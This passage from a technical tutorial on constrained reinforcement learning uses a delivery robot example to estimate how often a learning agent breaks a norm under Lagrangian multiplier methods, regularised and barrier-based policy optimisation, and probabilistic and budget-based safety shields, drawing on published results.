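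With $d = 0.05$, the robot again takes B three times, and λ rises to 0.285. A trip along C now adds only 0.005, so the robot makes 543 trips before λ reaches 3. It commits about 57 violations in these 546 episodes, again 30 more than the 27 the limit allows. Then it takes A, which lowers λ by 0.005 and makes C the better route. A trip along C raises λ back to 3, and the robot keeps alternating between the two. Its average violation rate is now 0.05, which meets the limit, but each episode on C still has a violation rate of 0.1, twice the limit.

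The designer can reduce the excess by starting λ higher. If λ starts at 3, the excess disappears. If it starts at 6 with $d = 0.05$, the robot takes the street for 600 episodes before it tries C and ends up with 30 fewer violations than the limit allows.

A larger step size also helps. With $\eta = 1$ and $d = 0.05$, λ reaches 3 after 42 episodes and about five violations. But a larger step also makes λ very sensitive to chance, because the robot measures individual slips, not averages. With $\eta = 5$, a single slip raises λ by 4.75, which keeps the robot on the street for many episodes. Each clean trip along C lowers λ by 0.25, so twelve in a row (a probability of about 28%) can bring λ from 3 to 0, and the robot then goes back to crossing the bed.

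A robot that has to learn the averages commits further violations, for the reasons given in the previous section. It has an advantage over a robot with a fixed penalty if $v_k$ includes violations from random exploration, because λ then adjusts to offset them. With 10% exploration, random choices cause about 0.037 violations per episode. Under a limit of 0.05, λ rises until the robot takes C in only about 15% of its non-exploratory episodes, which keeps the total at 0.05. If the limit is below 0.037, no value of λ can meet it, and λ keeps rising for as long as exploration continues.

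### Strong and weak violation

The alternating robot meets the limit on average but breaks it in every second episode. Researchers use two measures to tell these apart:

$$V_{\text{weak}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(J_c(\pi_k) - d\big), \qquad V_{\text{strong}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\; J_c(\pi_k) - d\big).$$

In weak violation, episodes below the limit cancel episodes above it. In strong violation, they count as zero. For the robot with $d = 0.05$, the two measures are equal at first and then move apart:

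| Episodes | Expected violations | Allowed by the limit | Weak violation | Strong violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 546 | 57 | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 50 | 30 | 41 |
| 10,000 | 530 | 500 | 30 | 266 |

λ tracks weak violation, so any method that keeps λ bounded also controls weak violation, even if the policy never settles. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, trace the issue to a 2020 paper by Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta. That paper proved that the weak violation of a plain primal-dual method grows no faster than $\sqrt{K}$, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, even if the agent must also learn the environment. It left open whether such a method could achieve anything similar for strong violation. Müller and colleagues note that a method could have zero weak violation while being unsafe in every second episode, and give the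 example of a vehicle that crashes into a wall in one episode and drives overly safely in the next.

A designer can estimate the total number of violations from the weak measure alone, since the expected total is $dK + V_{\text{weak}}$. A robot that tosses a coin before every delivery enters the bed as often as one that alternates. Strong violation matters if the designer has promised to keep to the limit in each episode, for instance because each day's deliveries affect a different resident. It also matters if someone stops training and deploys the current policy. If that policy is route C, the robot will slip on 10% of its deliveries from then on.

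Claims of "zero violation" may also refer to the weak measure. *Learning General Parameterized Policies for Infinite Horizon Average Reward Constrained MDPs* (Bai, Mondal and Aggarwal, 2024) defines violation as a sum in which positive and negative terms cancel, and lists several earlier methods with zero violation. The delivery robot would score zero on this measure if λ started at 3, although it would enter the bed about 50 times in 1,000 episodes.

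### Damping the oscillation

The robot alternates because A and C tie only when λ is exactly 3. Slightly below that value it always prefers C, and slightly above it always prefers A. No update of λ alone makes it toss a coin, which is the best policy here. Müller and colleagues solve this by adding two terms to the Lagrangian:

$$L_\tau(\pi,\lambda) = L(\pi,\lambda) + \tau\Big(\mathcal{H}(\pi) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2\Big).$$

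The entropy $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ is higher the more random the policy is, so the first term favours mixing the routes. The second term pulls λ towards zero, and the update becomes

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; (1-\eta\tau)\,\lambda_k + \eta\,(v_k - d)\big).$$

The share of trips along C now falls smoothly as λ rises, and λ can come to rest while the robot mixes the routes in fixed proportions. Setting $\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k$ shows that this happens at

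$$v = d + \tau\lambda.$$

The regularised robot therefore stops oscillating but stays slightly above the limit. If it picks the best policy for the new Lagrangian in each episode, then with $\tau = 0.001$ it takes C in about 53% of episodes and its violation rate is 0.053, a steady excess of about 3 violations per 1,000 episodes. With $\tau = 0.01$, it takes C in about 79% of episodes and the rate is 0.079, a steady excess of about 29 per 1,000. The alternating robot has a strong violation of 25 per 1,000 episodes, so too much regularisation is worse than none, even by the strong measure. It also does not remove the initial excess of about 30.

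Müller and colleagues tested their method on a randomly generated problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. They made the reward and the constraint conflict, because otherwise an agent can easily satisfy both and no oscillation occurs. The plain primal-dual method kept breaking the constraint throughout the experiment, while the regularised version settled down, although the plain method did better by the weak measure. Changing the step size affected how fast the plain method oscillated but did not make the oscillations smaller.

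They also proved the first bound on strong violation for a method of this kind. If τ and η shrink in a certain way as the planned number of episodes $K$ increases, both the strong violation and the reward lost relative to the best compliant policy grow no faster than $K^{0.93}$. This bound grows only slightly more slowly than $K$, becoming 72 times as large with a hundred times as many episodes. In their simulations, the settings from the proof needed many episodes to show any benefit, so they chose τ and η by experiment.

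A bound on strong violation also caps the number of episodes that exceed the limit by at least $x$. Each one adds at least $x$ to the sum, so there can be at most $V_{\text{strong}}/x$ of them. For a strong violation of 30 and $x = 0.05$, this allows at most 600 such episodes. The delivery robot had 546 before λ reached 3.

### Better bounds and what they assume

*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) reduced the bound from $K^{0.93}$ to $\sqrt{K}$ for both lost reward and strong violation. Efroni and colleagues had already reached this rate, but by solving a linear program in every episode, which is too slow for large problems.

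In the new method, the multiplier $\lambda$ is zero if the current policy appears to stay within the limit under an optimistic reading of the data, and $(L+1)/\rho$ if it doesn't, where $L$ is the number of steps per episode and $\rho$ is the largest margin by which any policy stays below the limit. For the delivery robot with $d = 0.05$, the street has a margin of 0.05, so $\lambda$ jumps between 0 and 40. If the robot switched to the best route each time, it would swing between the street and the bed. The method avoids this by changing the policy gradually, using an algorithm designed for rewards that may change arbitrarily between episodes.

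The rate $\sqrt{K}$ describes growth and does not give the designer a number. Apart from logarithms, a hidden constant and a smaller term, the bound for a single constraint is

$$L^3\,|X|\,\sqrt{|A|\,K},$$

where $|X|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. Take a grid of 25 cells with four possible moves and ten steps per episode. The proof counts each cell separately for each time step, so there are 250 states and the bound is $500{,}000\sqrt{K}$. An agent that broke the norm at every step would have at most $10K$ violations. If we set the hidden factors to one, the bound only becomes lower than this after 2.5 billion episodes. For smaller numbers of episodes, the designer has to rely on the λ formula or on experiments.

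Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, go further and bound strong violation by a constant, apart from logarithmic factors. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, combines regularisation with a safety margin $\epsilon_t$, so in episode $t$ it uses a limit of $d - \epsilon_t$ instead of $d$. For example, the regularised robot with $\tau = 0.001$ settled 0.003 above its limit of 0.05. With a limit of 0.047, it would have settled at 0.05. FlexDOME's margin shrinks roughly as $t^{-1/6}$, slowly enough to cover the remaining errors from regularisation and from learning the environment. The margin halves only when the number of episodes increases by a factor of 64. Using a margin reduces the reward, and the bound on the lost reward is of order $K^{5/6}$, worse than $\sqrt{K}$.

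The constant covers an initial phase in which the margin may be so large that no policy can satisfy the tightened limit. The proof assumes the worst possible violation in every episode of this phase, so the constant can be very large. In experiments on random problems with 20 states, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the margin by $10^{-5}$ because the theoretical value was too conservative. FlexDOME's strong violation then stayed nearly flat, while that of a plain primal-dual method and an earlier regularised one kept growing. The experiments support the idea of a shrinking margin, but the theorem does not apply to a margin this small.

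The proofs by Müller, Stradi, Zuo and their colleagues all assume that some policy stays strictly below the limit. This rules out $d = 0$, since no policy can commit fewer than zero violations. The theorems therefore don't cover "never enter the flower bed", although the λ formula still applies to it. A designer can set a small positive limit instead, but the margin ρ is then at most $d$, and Stradi and colleagues' bound on the lost reward grows in proportion to $1/\rho$. Their method also requires the value of ρ before learning starts. None of these methods prevents all violations while the agent learns. Doing so requires further knowledge, such as a safe starting policy.

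Other work concerns the policy at the end of training. The older guarantees for primal-dual methods apply to a mixture policy, which picks one of the policies from the training run at random each time. For the delivery robot with $d = 0.05$, this mixture has a violation rate of $0.05 + 30/K$, or 0.08 after 1,000 episodes and 0.053 after 10,000. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that storing every policy takes a lot of memory and that any single policy in the mixture may break the constraint badly. They prove that regularised methods can produce one final policy close to the optimum, and demonstrate this on a two-action problem where a plain primal-dual method oscillates. Their rates count computing steps and do not limit violations during training. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*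 (2026) notes that guarantees of this kind generally have this limitation.

Most of these results apply to problems small enough to store in a table. Bai and colleagues cover policies with adjustable parameters, such as neural networks, and prove a bound of order $T^{4/5}$ on weak violation over $T$ steps. They find that a smaller step size for λ reduces the lost reward but increases violations, which agrees with the excess of $3/\eta$ in the robot example. Their proof assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other under every policy, which is not true of a robot that can break down permanently.

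### Methods for neural networks

A neural network changes its policy gradually, so the policy can lag behind λ. Violations raise λ, and by the time the policy complies, λ may be far too high, making the policy overcautious until λ falls again. In *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) identify this lag as a main weakness of the multiplier method. They also object that λ responds only after the policy has crossed the limit.

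Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam, Held and colleagues introduced in 2017, calculates the multiplier afresh at every update and so avoids the lag. Each update looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that stay within the limit according to a prediction and differ only slightly from the current policy. The set of permitted policies around the current one is called a trust region, and its size δ limits how much the action probabilities may change. The prediction uses data from the old policy, so it can be wrong. In the worst case, the new policy exceeds the limit by

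$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\epsilon_c,$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the largest expected change in cost, over all states, from following the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the factor in front of $\epsilon_c$ is 1,400. The formula explains why small steps are safer, but it is too loose to predict how many violations a training run will produce.

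Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) kept the multiplier and borrowed a technique from control engineering. The λ formula above shows that the plain multiplier is proportional to the accumulated excess, which engineers call integral control. A PID controller adds a term proportional to the current excess and another for how fast violations are rising:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,(v_k - d) + K_I\, I_k + K_D\,\max(0,\; v_k - v_{k-1})\big).$$

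Here $I_k$ is the accumulated excess, and the designer chooses the three weights. The extra terms raise λ as soon as violations increase and lower it as soon as they stop, which can reduce the swings when the policy changes smoothly.

The delivery robot gains little from this. With $K_I = 0.1$, $K_P = 1$ and $K_D = 0$, the excess before it first takes the street is 29.5 instead of 30, because C exceeds the limit by only 0.05, so the proportional term adds only 0.05 to λ. Raising $K_P$ to 10 makes matters worse, because one trip across the bed then lifts λ to about 9.6. The robot switches to the street, λ drops to zero, and the robot returns to the bed.

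Yang and colleagues use a barrier instead, a penalty that begins before the policy reaches the limit. Let $x = J_c(\pi) - d$, which is negative while the policy complies, and let $b$ be a positive number that the designer chooses. The barrier subtracts $-\tfrac{1}{b}\log(-x)$ from the objective, which has the same effect as a multiplier of

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{b\,|x|}.$$

The multiplier grows as the policy approaches the limit. Within $1/b^2$ of the limit, and beyond it, the multiplier stays at $b$, because the logarithm would otherwise grow without bound. If the delivery robot maximises its reward minus this barrier with $b = 100$ and $d = 0.05$, it takes C in 47% of episodes and its violation rate is 0.047. It stays below the limit without oscillating and earns 1.14 instead of the optimal 1.15. But $b$ must be above 3, or the barrier will be too weak to keep the robot off C, so the designer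 again needs some idea of the right penalty.

The full method, PCPO, combines this barrier with a trust region and a bonus for exploring near the limit. Yang and colleagues compared it with six other methods on simulated robots that had to run under a speed limit. They set the cost limit at half the cost of an agent trained without constraints and ran each experiment with six random seeds. The table gives the average cost per episode, with 95% confidence intervals, for PCPO; IPO, an older barrier method; and TRPO-Lagrangian, which combines a trust region with an ordinary multiplier.

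| Robot | Cost limit | TRPO-Lagrangian | IPO | PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 259 ± 40 | 247 ± 10 | 239 ± 3 |
| Walker | 333 | 295 ± 61 | 344 ± 8 | 313 ± 18 |
| Ant | 465 | 467 ± 110 | 505 ± 25 | 449 ± 8 |
| HalfCheetah | 450 | 515 ± 294 | 476 ± 29 | 432 ± 16 |

PCPO's cost was below the limit on all four robots, while the other two methods exceeded it on three. The ordinary multiplier's average was often close to the limit, but its results varied far more between runs. This variation should matter more than the average to a designer who trains only once. In two navigation tasks, PCPO's cost also stayed below the limit throughout learning. The comparison did not include CPO or a PID controller.

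These figures are averages per episode, so an agent on HalfCheetah could accumulate a cost of 4.5 million in 10,000 episodes without ever exceeding its limit. Yang and colleagues also state that PCPO's cumulative violation is lower than that of multiplier methods by an amount that grows without bound. If only violations above the limit count, this cannot be true of every problem, because both totals are zero where no policy can exceed the limit.

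### What the limit leaves open about single episodes

Two policies can both meet the limit exactly but spread their violations differently across episodes. Suppose each time step on the bed counts as one violation and the limit is an average of one violation per episode. A robot that spends one step on the bed in every episode meets this limit, and so does a robot that stays off the bed in 99 episodes out of 100 and spends 100 steps on it in the other.

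The average limits how often episodes with many violations can occur. By Markov's inequality, a policy that averages $d$ violations per episode can have $n$ or more violations in at most a fraction $d/n$ of its episodes. With $d = 1$, at most 10% of episodes can contain ten or more violations. With $d = 0.05$, at most 5% can contain any. However, if 5% of deliveries contain a violation and deliveries are independent, the chance of completing 100 deliveries without a violation is only 0.6%.

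Kushwaha and colleagues describe alternatives for designers who need more than this. A limit on the probability of failure restricts the share of episodes with any violation, which is 100% for the robot that always takes one step on the bed and 1% for the other. A limit on the conditional value at risk restricts the average number of violations over the worst episodes. For the worst 5%, this average is 1 for the first robot and 20 for the second. The two limits therefore rank the robots in opposite order, and the designer has to decide whether frequent small breaches or rare large ones are worse. A limit on the conditional value at risk usually doesn't fit the standard constrained formulation and needs specialised algorithms.

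The limit also does not control who bears the violations. Suppose half of the deliveries go to one garden and half to another, with the same three routes at each. A robot that always takes the edge of the bed at the first garden and the street at the second meets the limit of 0.05 and earns 1.15 on average, the same as a robot that tosses a coin between these routes at both gardens. But the owner of the first garden has a robot in the flowers on one in ten deliveries. A separate limit for each garden would rule this out, but each limit needs its own multiplier. If both multipliers start at zero with $\eta = 0.1$, the robot exceeds the limit by 30 violations at each garden before they reach 3, so the total initial excess doubles to 60.

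## Estimating violations under a shield whose model is correct

A reward penalty or a multiplier changes the agent's behaviour only after violations have occurred. A shield can block an action the agent has never tried, because the designer supplies a safety model before the first episode. If that model is correct, meaning its transition probabilities match the environment's, the number of violations depends on the safety threshold, how far ahead the shield checks, and what happens when no action is safe.

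### How a shield is built

The designer first combines the safety model with the norm's automaton, which gives the enlarged states $x = (s,q)$ described earlier. The next step is to compute $m(x)$, the lowest probability of ever breaking the norm from $x$ onwards, if the agent acts as safely as it can:

$$m(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } q \text{ is "violated",} \\ \min_a \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a)\, m(x') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

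The predicted probability of violation for an action is the average of $m$ over the states it can lead to:

$$p(x,a) = \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a)\, m(x').$$

The shield allows the action if $p(x,a) \le \varepsilon$. For the valve that must stay open for three readings, closing it has a predicted violation probability of 1 in the state "open for one reading" and 0 in the state "open for three or more".

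The calculation includes delayed consequences. In the alley described earlier, the robot enters the flower bed on its third step whatever it does. Every state inside the alley therefore has $m = 1$, and the shield blocks the turn into the alley in the first episode, whereas a robot with a reward penalty had to enter the bed three times to learn to avoid the alley.

Computers usually find $m$ by value iteration. They start with 1 for the violated pairs and 0 for all others, then apply the formula repeatedly. The values rise towards the correct ones, so a designer who stops too early builds the shield from values that are too low. If the robot on a wet slope has a 1% chance of sliding into the bed at each step, the true value of $m$ is 1, but the computed value after ten rounds is only 0.096. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement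 Learning*, therefore use a version of value iteration that also computes an upper bound, and build the shield from that bound.

The safety model can leave out anything irrelevant to the norm. One of the tests used a version of Pac-Man in which the player collects coins in a maze while avoiding a ghost. The safety model left out the coins, which would have made the number of states astronomically large, but it still had more than 100,000 states.

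### Absolute and probabilistic shields

An absolute shield, such as the one by Alshiekh and colleagues, permits no risk. Könighofer and colleagues describe its construction as a game in which an opponent, instead of chance, decides how the environment responds. A state is dangerous if, whatever the agent does, the opponent can move it into an unsafe state or another dangerous one. An algorithm starts from the unsafe states and works backwards, adding dangerous states until it finds no more. In their drone example, cell 4A is dangerous because the wind can push the drone into a building whether it flies north or east. The shield allows only actions that keep the agent out of dangerous states whatever the opponent does. If the model is correct and the agent starts in a safe state, the expected number of violations is zero for any learning algorithm and any amount of exploration.

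An absolute shield can be too strict, since it treats a one-in-a-million accident like a certain one. Probabilistic shields, which Jansen and colleagues introduced in 2020, accept some risk. One version blocks an action if its risk is more than a certain multiple of the lowest risk available. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which this version blocked every risky action, because the lowest risk was zero and any multiple of zero is zero. The delivery robot would have the same problem, as the street carries no risk, but a fixed threshold $\varepsilon$ avoids it.

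For the delivery robot, the predicted probabilities of a violation are 0 for the street (A), 1 for the way across the bed (B) and 0.1 for the edge of the bed (C). With a threshold of 0.05, the shield blocks B and C, and the robot takes the street from the first episode. It commits no violations but receives 0.3 less reward per episode than it would on C, or 300 less over 1,000 episodes. It gives up 3 units of reward for each violation it avoids, which is also the penalty at which A and C were equally good.

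| Threshold ε | Allowed routes | Reward after learning | Violations per 1,000 episodes, no exploration | Violations per 1,000 episodes, 10% exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | A | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| from 0.1 to just below 1 | A, C | 1.3 | 100 | 95 |
| 1 | A, B, C | 1.5 | 1,000 | 937 |

The exploration floor of 37 violations has disappeared from the first row because the shield also applies to random choices. The threshold is a poor estimate of the violation rate. With one decision per episode, it is an upper limit on that rate, but a threshold of 0.09 leads to no violations and a threshold of 0.9 leads to only about 100 per 1,000 episodes.

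### Removing actions or replacing them

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose any action, then replaces it if it is unsafe. Both prevent the same violations, but they affect learning differently. Könighofer and colleagues note that a pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of allowed actions, while a post-shield works with any algorithm. The post-shield's replacement can be a fixed action such as braking, the safest action, or the allowed action with the highest estimated return.

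A post-shield can lead the agent to credit the wrong action with a reward. Suppose the robot chooses B, the shield sends it down the street, and the robot receives 1.0. If the system records this as the reward for B, the robot learns that crossing the bed is as good as taking the street. Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the action the robot actually took.

The robot's own estimates need not reflect the norm in either case. A robot that trained with a pre-shield has never tried B or C. If the owner removes the shield and the robot keeps learning, it will eventually find that B gives a reward of 1.5 and break the norm in about 937 of every 1,000 episodes. An estimate of zero violations therefore holds only while the shield is running.

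### Risk that adds up over an episode

Most tasks require many decisions per episode, and the shield applies its threshold to each one separately. Suppose a delivery passes four gardens, each with a street and an edge, and ends if the robot slips. With a threshold of 0.1, the shield allows the edge at the first garden, since the robot could take the street at the other three. At the second garden it allows the edge again for the same reason, and so on. A robot that always takes the edge slips with probability

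$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34,$$

so about 344 of 1,000 deliveries end in the flowers, although the threshold suggests at most 100. Könighofer and colleagues present a model with the same numbers and acknowledge that their own shields behave in this way.

If the shield applies a threshold of $\varepsilon$ to each decision, the probability of a violation over $T$ decisions can reach $1-(1-\varepsilon)^T$. For 20 decisions and a threshold of 0.05, this is 64%. The designer can instead divide the intended limit on total risk by the number of decisions. For the four gardens and a limit of 0.1, this gives a threshold of 0.025. The total risk then stays below 0.1, but the shield blocks the edge at every garden, even though the robot could safely take it at one of them.

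A shield could instead allow the edge only if the robot has not taken it before. Könighofer and colleagues object that such rules block actions because of earlier risks that turned out well. But a limit per episode counts all deliveries from the start. If 1,000 deliveries take the edge at the first garden, about 100 end there. If the other 900 then take it at the second garden, about 90 more end there, and the total of about 190 exceeds the limit.

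Remembering past risks solves the four-garden problem, but not every problem. Heck and colleagues prove that, for limits strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can both guarantee the limit in every environment and leave every safe policy unchanged. In a garden version of their example, a coin toss sends the robot to one of two gardens, where it can either take the street or cross the bed, and the limit is one violation in two episodes. A policy that crosses the bed in only one of the gardens meets the limit, whichever garden it is, but a policy that crosses in both breaks the norm in every episode.

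When the robot tries to cross at the first garden, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done at the second. If it allows the crossing at both gardens, it permits the third policy. If it blocks the crossing at either one, it interferes with a policy that meets the limit. This conflict doesn't arise with a limit of zero, where the absolute shield blocks only unsafe policies.

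Heck and colleagues call one compromise the optimistic shield. It multiplies the extra risk of each choice on the path so far by the probability of reaching that choice, then adds up the results. If the next choice would push the total over the limit, the shield allows only the safest actions. At the four gardens, the first edge adds 0.1. A second would add $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, so the shield blocks it. With the coin toss, a crossing at either garden adds $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, which is within the limit, so the shield allows both. A pessimistic shield assumes that the robot does the worst possible thing on the paths not taken. It guarantees that the limit is met but blocks both crossings, and in the tests it was as strict as the absolute shield.

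### A violation budget

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues solve the problem by having the agent declare its plans. At the start of an episode, the agent receives a violation budget $u_0$, which is the highest acceptable probability of a violation. With each action it also decides how much budget it will have in each possible next state. The shield accepts the decision if

$$\sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a)\,u(x') \le u \qquad \text{and} \qquad u(x') \ge m(x').$$

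The first condition prevents the expected budget from rising. The second ensures that the agent's budget is never less than the lowest risk it can achieve. Together they keep the violation probability at or below $u_0$. Since $m = 1$ once the agent has broken the norm, the budget must also be 1 in every episode with a violation. If the violation probability were higher than $u_0$, the expected budget would have risen above $u_0$, which the first condition rules out.

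At the four gardens, a robot that starts with $u_0 = 0.1$ must reserve a budget of 1 for the case where it slips on the first edge. This uses $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$, so if it gets past safely, it has no budget left and must take the street at the other gardens. If it starts with $u_0 = 0.2$ and doesn't slip, it has $0.1/0.9 \approx 0.111$ left after the first edge and about 0.012 after the second. It can then take the third edge with probability of about 12%.

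In the coin-toss example, the robot must split its budget before it knows which garden it will visit. It can reserve a budget of 1 for the first garden and 0 for the second, or the reverse, or 0.5 for each. This split gives the shield the information it lacked before, so it can allow every safe policy without allowing the unsafe combination. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the best policy under an exact version of this shield is also the best of all policies that respect the limit.

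On the original three routes, a shield with a threshold of 0.05 blocks C completely, while one with a budget of 0.05 lets the robot choose C with a probability of 50%. With the budget shield, the robot can earn an average of 1.15 and commit about 50 violations in 1,000 episodes. This is the best policy under a cost limit of 0.05, and it is reached without the 30 additional violations that the multiplier method needed to find it. The budget resets every episode, so the expected number of episodes with a violation is at most $u_0 N$ after $N$ episodes.

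Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shield in six environments with limits between 0.001 and 0.05, and it kept the agent within the limit throughout training in all of them. In the Pac-Man game, the limit was 0.01 and training lasted 500,000 steps. If every episode ran for the full 1,000 steps, the agent would play 500 episodes, with at most five expected violations. Learning was usually slightly slower than without a shield, and much slower in two tasks where the shortest way to the goal ran through lava. Two constrained methods, CPO and one with a multiplier, also seemed to learn the constraint, but neither achieved a good reward in all the environments.

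Heck and colleagues instead build the shield gradually. Their online shield starts as an absolute shield and records the choices it blocks. After each episode, it permits some of these choices in future, provided that even the worst policy it then allows stays within the limit. In the coin-toss example, it would permit the crossing at whichever garden the robot tried first and keep blocking the other. Permitting a choice in the middle of an episode would invalidate the guarantee.

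The table compares this shield with two others. The additive shield judges each step separately and blocks any action that would raise the lowest achievable risk by more than a set amount. All the agents had already learned to maximise reward without regard for safety, so the figures describe finished policies. The percentages in brackets are the share of choices the shield left unchanged.

| Task | Limit per episode | No shield | Absolute shield | Additive shield | Online shield |
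|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0 (2%) | 0 (2%) | 0.100 (20%) |
| Power management | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0 (77%) | 0.479 (100%) | 0.047 (84%) |
| Drone delivery | 0.20 | 0.240 | 0 (21%) | 0.240 (100%) | 0.160 (54%) |

In the power management task, the additive shield had no effect, and the agent broke the norm almost ten times as often as the limit allowed. In the corridor, the same type of shield was as strict as an absolute one. A designer who estimated violations from a per-step threshold would have been wrong in both cases.

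### Danger beyond the lookahead

So far $m$ has covered the whole future. Many shields look only $h$ steps ahead, which takes less computing. In the alley, a lookahead of two steps gives the turn a risk of zero because the robot reaches the bed on the third step. The shield therefore allows the turn even though its model is correct, and by the time it detects the danger, the robot can no longer avoid the violation.

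Könighofer and colleagues point out that a very long lookahead can make almost every action look unsafe, because an event with a tiny probability at every step will eventually happen. If the robot has an unavoidable risk of 0.1% per step, its risk is 2% over 20 steps but 63% over 1,000. With a threshold of 0.05, no action is safe once the lookahead exceeds 51 steps. They suggest setting the lookahead to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time that a safety procedure takes.

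### When no action is safe

An agent can end up in a state where every action's risk exceeds the threshold, for example after an accident whose probability was low enough for the shield to allow it. The designer has to provide a fallback rule for such states. The shield-building software presented in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defaults to the lowest-risk actions. A drone could also have a fixed fallback, such as landing.

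The choice of fallback affects the estimate. Suppose the street is closed on 10% of days, and on those days the delivery robot has only B and C. Both have risks above the threshold of 0.05, so the fallback applies. If the fallback is to take the lowest-risk option, the robot chooses C. Over 1,000 deliveries this happens about 100 times and causes about ten violations. If the fallback is to stay at home, there are no violations on those days, but about 100 parcels do not arrive.

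The lowest-risk rule also gives no guidance after a violation, because every action has a predicted violation probability of 1 once the automaton is in its "violated" state. A robot that has slipped into the bed may then stay there or trample through the rest of it. If the designer counts violations per step, they have to either include these further steps in the estimate or reset the automaton so that the shield tries to prevent the next violation.

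### Violations in training runs

Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver packages while a second drone flew nearby. Their absolute shield assumed the second drone was trying to cause a collision. Over five runs, the shielded agent never collided and learned the task in a fraction of the time an unshielded agent needed. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward, but only after many collisions.

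In another test, the wind blew the drone off course with a probability of 5%. The shields looked 20 steps ahead and had risk thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer violations during training. With the two shields that accepted some risk, the drone learned faster and earned a higher reward than with the zero-risk shield or no shield. The zero-risk shield made the drone fly all the way around a building, while the other two let it fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than an unshielded drone would.

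Pranger and Könighofer provide a good test of shields with correct models. Their MiniGridSafe environments are small grids, and the software generates the safety model directly from each grid's definition. They trained agents with and without a pre-shield in two environments and averaged the results over five runs.

In the first environment, the agent had to reach a goal without falling into lava. On some tiles it slipped north or south with a probability of 10%. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. Shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 kept the agent at a distance from the lava. The shielded agent earned a high reward early in training and committed only a few violations. Some violations can be expected even with a correct model, because both thresholds are above zero and apply to each step separately. The unshielded agent also learned to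 earn a reasonable reward, but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

In the second environment, the agent had to avoid an adversary that patrolled the grid. The shield had a threshold of zero and assumed the worst possible behaviour by the adversary. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary effectively, and the number of captures rose steadily. It received −1 for each capture, so the reward penalty failed to teach it the norm within the training time.

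### Norms with exceptions and conflicts

Neufeld and colleagues developed a normative supervisor in 2021 for the legal and ethical norms that temporal logic suits less well. Before each action, the supervisor translates the current state and the norms into a logical theory. A theorem prover then works out which actions the norms forbid, and the supervisor removes those actions from the agent's options.

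*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* applies the supervisor to a version of Pac-Man in which the player can earn extra points by eating ghosts after swallowing a power pellet. The norm requires Pac-Man to be benevolent. Under further rules, eating a person is not benevolent and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person, so the theorem prover concludes that Pac-Man must not eat blue ghosts. A later rule can make an exception, such as permission to eat blue ghosts.

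When two norms conflict, a priority order may decide between them. The paper gives the example of a parent who breaks the speed limit to get a dying child to hospital. If the duty to hurry has priority, speeding counts as compliant and does not add to the violation count. If every available action is still forbidden, the supervisor scores each one by how much of the normative system it violates and allows only those that violate it least. For example, if the delivery robot had to cross either the bed alone or both the bed and a forbidden playground, it would have to cross the bed alone.

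The supervisor needs only labels for the current state, not a model of the environment. But it checks only whether an action is forbidden now, so it cannot predict whether an allowed action will lead to a violation later. It works like a shield with a very short lookahead.

The experiments compared ordinary Q-learning agents with norm-guided agents, which also learned a separate estimate of future violations from a penalty signal. The small maze had one ghost, and the large maze had two. Agents trained for 9,000 games in the small maze and 300 in the large one, and the figures come from 1,000 test games after training. The supervisor filtered actions only during the test games, so the table does not show how many violations the supervisor would prevent during learning.

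| Maze | Agent | Supervisor | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Q-learning | off | 68.5% | 442 | 851 |
| Small | Q-learning | on | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Small | Norm-guided | off | 82.0% | 434 | 142 |
| Small | Norm-guided | on | 86.3% | 448 | 1 |
| Large | Q-learning | off | 90.8% | 1,546 | 1,669 |
| Large | Q-learning | on | 91.1% | 1,216 | 43 |
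| Large | Norm-guided | off | 91.9% | 1,228 | 34 |
| Large | Norm-guided | on | 90.4% | 1,204 | 21 |

In the small maze, the supervisor stopped the Q-learning agent from eating ghosts but greatly reduced its score. That agent had learned to play without the supervisor and could not adapt when the supervisor blocked some of its moves. An agent trained under supervision might have done better. The norm-guided agent's score did not fall, because it already avoided most of the forbidden moves. It ate one ghost by accident when the two collided just as it swallowed the power pellet.

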